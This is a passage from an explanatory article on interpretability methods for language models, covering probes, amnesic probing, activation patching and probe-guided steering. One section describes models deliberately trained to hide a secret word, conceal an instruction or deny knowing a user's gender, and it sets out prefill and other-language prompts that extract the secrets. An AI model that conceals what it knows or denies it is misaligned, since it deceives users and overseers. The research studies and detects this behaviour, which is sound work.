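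Comparing the encoder's output at the marked locations gave the right answer every time, which is unsurprising because the matching shapes were identical down to the pixel and the method was given the locations. A fairer probe, which read only the state from which the model produces its answer, scored 64%. A gap of 21 points remained after correcting for the model's preference for particular letters. Unlike the small Qwen model's failure on logic, this failure is not mainly due to cut-offs.

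The gap was also almost as large for shapes with ordinary names as for squiggles, although both the model and the probe did better with nameable shapes. The model could usually name the marked shape, and could find the letter beside a shape when given its name. Doing both in turn would have given the right answer about 82% of the time, but the model scored only 63%. Like RDS, who sometimes reached a colour name by way of an object, the model had an indirect route but did not use it reliably.

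When matching corresponding parts of different objects in photographs, the model failed at an earlier stage. The probe on the answer state was about 43% accurate, no better than the model. Comparing states at the marked image locations was 16 points more accurate than that probe, so the image tokens contained information that did not reach the answer state.

Zhang then trained about 0.02% of the model's parameters, in the parts that compare the two images. Accuracy rose from 43% to 71%, so much of the missing ability could be added without a new encoder. But training the same number of randomly chosen parts in the same layers raised accuracy to 68%, so the gain depended only slightly on choosing the parts that compare the images.

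### Naming errors after artificial damage

There would be a better case for giving a model's naming errors a clinical name if they resembled patients' errors. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters to 88 people who had aphasia, a language disorder, after a stroke. The model and the patients named the same 175 pictures. The researchers damaged the model by adding random noise to its weights, and collected about 37 million responses at different levels of damage.

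They sorted the responses into eight kinds and asked whether the patients and the damaged model produced each kind for the same pictures. The patients' and model's responses were reliably correlated for six kinds, including correct answers and errors of meaning such as "dog" for "cat", with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.50. The correlation was weak and not statistically significant for words that only sound similar, such as "mat" for "cat" (0.11), and for invented words unrelated to the target (0.08).

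Yang and colleagues had predicted this difference, because the model writes pieces of words and has no stage that assembles speech sounds. Their result fits the idea that people choose a word and then work out how to pronounce it. But the contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the confidence intervals for errors of meaning and similar-sounding words overlap, and the correlation for similar-sounding words reached 0.27 when the damage was in one layer.

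The patients and the model were also alike mostly in which pictures were difficult. Excluding failures to respond, the patients' most common error for a picture never matched the model's. Patients often produced distorted words, while the model tended to give no answer or meaningless text. Some pictures may be hard for both simply because the objects or their names are unusual.

The correlation between the model's and the patients' success across pictures was only 0.13 before the researchers added noise, and it rose above 0.5 with enough noise. The model therefore resembled the patients mainly after this artificial damage, whereas the models in Grid2Matrix made their errors without it.

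## Testing whether a model uses what a probe finds

Researchers can remove one kind of information from a language model's hidden states, or swap in a different value, and then run the same prompt again, which no clinician can do with RDS or MAH. If the answer changes, something in what they altered affected it. Such experiments can show that a model uses information, although they can mislead in several ways. To show that the information is usable, researchers also need the model to do a task with it unaided.

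### Information the task did not need

Models carry a lot of information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One version of the training data had only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the judgement. A probe could still tell past from present tense 82.8% of the time in one of these networks, compared with 82.9% in the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

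Most of this information came from the lists of numbers that initially represented each word, which had been learned from other text. When the researchers started with random lists instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Their filter's tense labels matched the standard ones only 89% of the time, so a little useful variation in tense may have remained.

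An artificial task avoids that problem. The network received two strings of letters and classified whether they began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states kept less information about it.

If a probe detects a property equally well whether or not a task needs it, the probe's success is no evidence that the model uses the property for that task. If the probe does better when the task needs the property, training probably helped preserve the property in the network, but the network may still not use it in a given answer.

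### Removing a direction

Amnesic probing tests for use more directly. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proceed as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.
2. Remove the part of each hidden state that lies along the probe's weights. For a single list of weights w of length 1, this gives h′ = h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its directions too. Repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
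4. Pass the altered hidden states to the rest of the model and measure how much worse it does its task.

Any large change to the hidden states could harm the model's performance, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT was right about 94% of the time before they removed any directions.

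| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT seems to use parts of speech to predict words. A probe could easily decode whether a word started a phrase, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may already have used it in an earlier layer. The result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting. When they hid the word, removing the same information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

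The original removal method is crude. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with a finer set of 45 parts of speech. The method removed 765 directions from hidden states of only 768 numbers. Word prediction accuracy fell to 14.6%, but it fell to 4.9% when random directions were removed instead, so the result couldn't show that parts of speech mattered.

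They also tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the average hidden state of each class from the average of the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Each method needed to remove only 45 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 65.4% with mean projection and 71.0% with LEACE, while removing 45 random directions barely affected it. BERT therefore does use parts of speech, or something closely tied to them.

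The size of the effect is much less certain. Removing information about grammatical relations between words lowered the model's accuracy by about 85 percentage points with the old method, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Most of the drop with the old method probably came from unintended damage to other information.

Even a precise removal can take out more than the property being tested. On the hue circle described earlier, the probe for green has weights (−0.5, 0.866). Removing that direction sends the hues at 90 and 330 degrees to the same point, (0.43, 0.25), so the system would start to match two very different colours. This drop in matching accuracy shows that the system uses something along the direction, in this case hue. A researcher might wrongly conclude that it had been using the category green, which it doesn't have.

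A null result is also hard to interpret. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small models on sequences such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, but removing that information made no difference to accuracy on the harder versions of the task.

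The researchers then blocked a single attention link, through which a closing bracket gets information from its matching opening bracket. Accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 points, compared with about one point when they blocked a random link. Further experiments suggested that information about depth and distance helps to set up this link, so the model does use depth, in a way that the first removal had missed.

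Other kinds of network also show a gap between what a probe finds and what the network uses. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Removing the directions its probes found did about as much harm as random controls, and much less than changing the whole state. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, which handles images and text. A probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, but an intervention had by far its clearest effect at one layer, which the probe's accuracy could not have identified.

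Conversely, poor decoding doesn't prove that a hidden state is unimportant. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some hidden states in the middle layers changed the model's count, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

### Swapping activations and the dormant pathway

Researchers can also replace information instead of removing it. In activation patching, they run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save a hidden state. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and replace the new state with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved state carried something that affects the answer.

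Copying a whole state changes many things at once. To test one property, researchers copy only the part along a direction v of length 1:

h′ = h + (v·h* − v·h)v

Here h* is the saved state and h is the state it partly replaces. The model then has the first prompt's value along v and the second prompt's values in every other direction.

A simpler method adds the same multiple of v to every hidden state. This can change answers without giving the model any information about the particular question. For the small Qwen model that always answered YES, a constant push towards NO would work like moving the cut-off between YES and NO.

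Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised the main objection to swapping along a direction, which is that it can activate a pathway the model does not normally use. Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

- hidden units: (x, 0, x)
- output: 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and swaps in the value from a run on 5 along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which mixes the first two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. The swap appears to succeed completely, although the network never uses the second unit to copy a number.

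They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, when it completed sentences. One example says that Mary and John went to a shop, and stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to. The correct completion is "Mary", and the model relies partly on the order of the names to predict it. Copying the entire state of one component from a sentence with the names reversed made the model's preference for the correct name 8% stronger. But copying only the part of that state along a direction the researchers had trained to have an effect weakened the preference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of this direction that cannot reach the output, the reduction was only 13.5%.

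Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this last test also rejects good explanations. They apply it to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the number. When they remove the part that has no effect on the output, the swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the toy network has only one output and both directions leave the same remaining direction. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, and Wu and colleagues are right that it is not a general detector of illusions.

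They also argue that the GPT-2 result shows little, because the swap changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. This seems reasonable, but it does not explain why one direction had a large effect when the whole component did not shift the preference the expected way.

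*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) has the best explanation so far. It proves that if we split a hidden state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up approximately to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others push the output back. In the toy network, swapping the misleading direction adds 4 to the output, swapping the third unit adds 4, and swapping the remaining direction, (1/√2, −1/√2, 0), subtracts 4. The total is 4, the true change from 1 to 5.

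Training a direction to have the largest possible effect tends to pick out parts whose effects other parts normally cancel. In a task about film reviews, one such direction moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's output three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Training the direction to match the real effect instead, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess.

They propose also reporting the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. This check would flag the GPT-2 direction, whose effect of 46.7% is far above the whole state's −8%, but not the toy direction, whose effect equals the whole state's. A learned direction that passes the check could therefore still be misleading, but one whose effect greatly exceeds the whole state's is poor evidence of what the model normally does.

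### Making a model follow the probe

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, tried to correct a model's wrong answers using what a probe finds. From the hidden state just before the model chooses an option, they trained a knowledge probe to predict the correct option and a prediction probe to predict the model's choice.

The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 11 sets of multiple-choice questions. On five sets that mainly test factual knowledge, the knowledge probe was at most 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the model, and sometimes less accurate. On reasoning questions, it was 2.5 to 5.5 points more accurate. The largest gaps were on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on questions that invite stereotypes about age.

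The angle between the two probes' weights grew in later layers until the weights were almost perpendicular. For Llama, disagreement between the knowledge probe and the model was higher on question sets where this angle was larger (a rank correlation of 0.98 across eight sets). For Qwen, the correlation was 0.62 and not statistically significant.

Their method, KAPPA, changes the hidden state as little as possible while making the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's:

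h′ = h + P(PᵀP)⁻¹(αs_K − s_P)

P holds the prediction probe's weights, s_K and s_P are the two probes' scores for the options, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose there is one option, the hidden state is (−1, 3), the prediction weights are (2, 0) and the knowledge weights are (0, 1). The prediction score is −2 and the knowledge score is 3. With α = 1, KAPPA adds 2.5 to the first number in the hidden state, giving (1.5, 3). This raises the prediction score to 3, equal to the knowledge score.

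The main experiments used an α of 30 for changes to one layer and 10 for changes to several, so the method pushed the prediction scores far beyond the knowledge scores. The table gives accuracy for changes to six layers.

| Questions | Llama alone | Llama probe | Llama with KAPPA | Qwen alone | Qwen probe | Qwen with KAPPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 76.3% | 73.5% | 58.8% | 80.1% | 64.1% |
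| Age stereotypes | 59.9% | 89.1% | 76.8% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Religious stereotypes | 67.6% | 78.1% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| Algorithmic reasoning | 45.1% | 50.7% | 50.1% | 51.0% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Language reasoning | 59.6% | 63.5% | 60.2% | 61.1% | 66.2% | 63.6% |
| School mathematics | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 47.8% | 50.3% | 49.2% |

On TruthfulQA, KAPPA closed about 86% of the gap for Llama but only 25% for Qwen. In the newer Qwen3 family, the gap shrank as model size increased, from 22 points in the 4B model to 14 in the 14B and about 10 in the 32B.

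The clearest failure was on school mathematics with Qwen3 14B. Changing one layer lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 53.0%, while agreement with the knowledge probe rose from 63.5% to 73.8%. The probe was right only 56.6% of the time, so the method had made the model agree more often with a probe that was less accurate than the unchanged model. On social science questions, changing six layers lowered Llama's accuracy from 74.0% to 70.5%.

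Probes trained on one set of questions often helped little on another, though they transferred better between sets that needed similar skills. When Qwen2.5 7B wrote its own answers without seeing any options, KAPPA raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% and lowered it on mathematics from 91.6% to 90.7%. The model's own score on mathematics was 91.6% when it wrote freely, probably because it could work through the steps, but only 47.8% with multiple-choice options. The probe found the right option only half the time, so a probe taken just before a quick answer is a poor guide to what a model can work out.

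Response bias may explain part of the gap on stereotypes. For about half of these questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. Llama chose that option only 13% to 27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues picked prompts that balanced the model's choices between option positions, but this does not correct a bias against a particular kind of answer. They also did not compare the knowledge probe with a classifier trained on the wording alone, so some of the probe's success may come from how correct options are phrased.

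KAPPA shows that later layers respond to the prediction direction. It doesn't show that they can use the information the knowledge probe found, because the probe works out the answer and the formula writes it into the model. Similarly, RDS would name colours better if a clinician decoded "red" from his brain scan and told him the answer. A useful control would replace the knowledge probe's scores with random answers. If the model gave those answers just as readily, KAPPA's success would show that the prediction direction affects the model's output, but would reveal very little about the model's knowledge.

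### Models trained to withhold a fact

Sometimes a model can use information freely but has learned not to report it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built such models on purpose, so they knew what each was hiding:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- Another follows an instruction written in a simple code, such as to reply in Polish, but will not reveal the instruction.
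- A third gives advice suited to a user of one gender, but denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers checked that the models used their secrets. They gave the second model coded instructions it had not seen in training, and asked the third to choose between two answers when only the user's gender determined which was right. All three did far better than the original models, and about as well as those models did when the prompt contained the secret. This is much better evidence of usable information than a probe score, because the models did the tasks themselves.

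A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret. It did better on most tests when it received words decoded from the secret-keeper's hidden states. The same method applied to the original model generally gave no help, so the signal came from what the secret-keeper had learned. (The exception was the coded instruction, which the original model could partly decode already.)

An earlier draft of the study made these methods look unrealistically good because the researchers had trained two of the models almost entirely on material about their secrets. This training left strong traces in the hidden states even when the secret was irrelevant. Mixing in ten times as much ordinary conversation reduced the problem.

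Decoding worked less well when someone asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without retrieving the secret, so its hidden states may not contain it then. A probe's failure on a refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has the information in other contexts.

In the most effective method, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This needed no access to hidden states. This method and a variant in which the model continued the user's side of the conversation together revealed the gender or the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. The method worked less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word in English, but asking for it in another language helped.

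The secret-keeping models can report the fact, but their training stops them in most conversations. Colour agnosia doesn't help explain that kind of failure. MAH tries to name colours by indirect means, and his difficulty extends to tasks that require no report. For example, colour gave him no measurable help with natural scenes. The models, by contrast, do well whenever they can act on the fact and fail only when someone asks for it. The closest human comparison is a person keeping a secret.

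### One probe result, step by step

The small Qwen model that called every argument valid is a good example of how to test a probe result, because Villuri and colleagues have already done part of the test. The full test would have six steps.

1. *Record the model's output.* The model was right 50% of the time and always answered YES. This justifies saying that it does not report validity with this prompt. If worked examples or written reasoning repair the answers, the failure belongs to the prompt or to the lack of room to work, and we should not call it an inability to report.

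2. *Force a choice between two items.* Show the model a valid and an invalid conclusion together, in both orders, and ask which one follows. If it chooses well, it can use information about validity without any probe, and its bias towards YES was hiding this. If it does no better than chance, the information may be missing, or the model may have trouble comparing two items.

3. *Measure the logit margin.* Changing the cut-off repaired most of the errors. That justifies saying that the model's own scores already separate valid from invalid arguments fairly well. Only what a probe finds beyond this is a candidate for hidden information. If the margin had been at chance, the case for hidden information would depend entirely on the later steps.

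4. *Train a probe, with controls.* The probe ranked the conclusions better than the margin did, but much of its success did not depend on the premises. The researcher should also apply the earlier controls for random labels, surface wording and untrained networks. If the probe clearly beats all of these, validity is decodable. If it doesn't, the probe may have found the wording of the conclusions, and there is no reason to continue with that direction.

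5. *Intervene.* Take a valid and an invalid version of the same argument and swap their hidden states along the probe's direction. The answers may stay at YES, so the measure should be the change in the margin. The researcher should do this well before the final layer, where the margin is a weighted sum of the hidden state and any overlapping direction would move it by simple arithmetic. Copying the whole state and swapping along random directions give the comparisons.

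If the margin moves the right way, by more than it does with random directions and no more than it does with the whole state, the model probably uses something along that direction. A change much larger than the one the whole state produces may come from a pathway that is normally inactive or cancelled out. If the margin doesn't move, we have found no use of the direction at that layer in this experiment, and we should test other layers and a gentle removal before concluding more.

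6. *Transfer to a second task.* Give the model a short chain of reasoning with one faulty step and ask for the number of that step. Keep the direction from the first task and do not fit it again. If the model finds the faulty step, and swapping along the old direction changes its choice as predicted, it can use the same information for two different purposes. That would justify calling the information usable, at least for those tasks. If the model succeeds but the direction has no effect, it can judge validity by some means the probe did not find. If both fail, the earlier results justify saying only that the information is decodable and, if step 5 succeeded, that the model uses it in the first task.

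A model might pass the second, fifth and sixth steps and still deny the answer when asked directly. The researcher should then start the model's reply for it, ask in another language, and compare the model with the version from before its latest training. If the earlier version gave the answer when asked directly, or the later one gives it once the researcher has started its reply, training has probably taught the model to withhold it. If every attempt fails, it is more plausible that the model can't report the answer, though a model trained well enough to withhold it could produce the same result.
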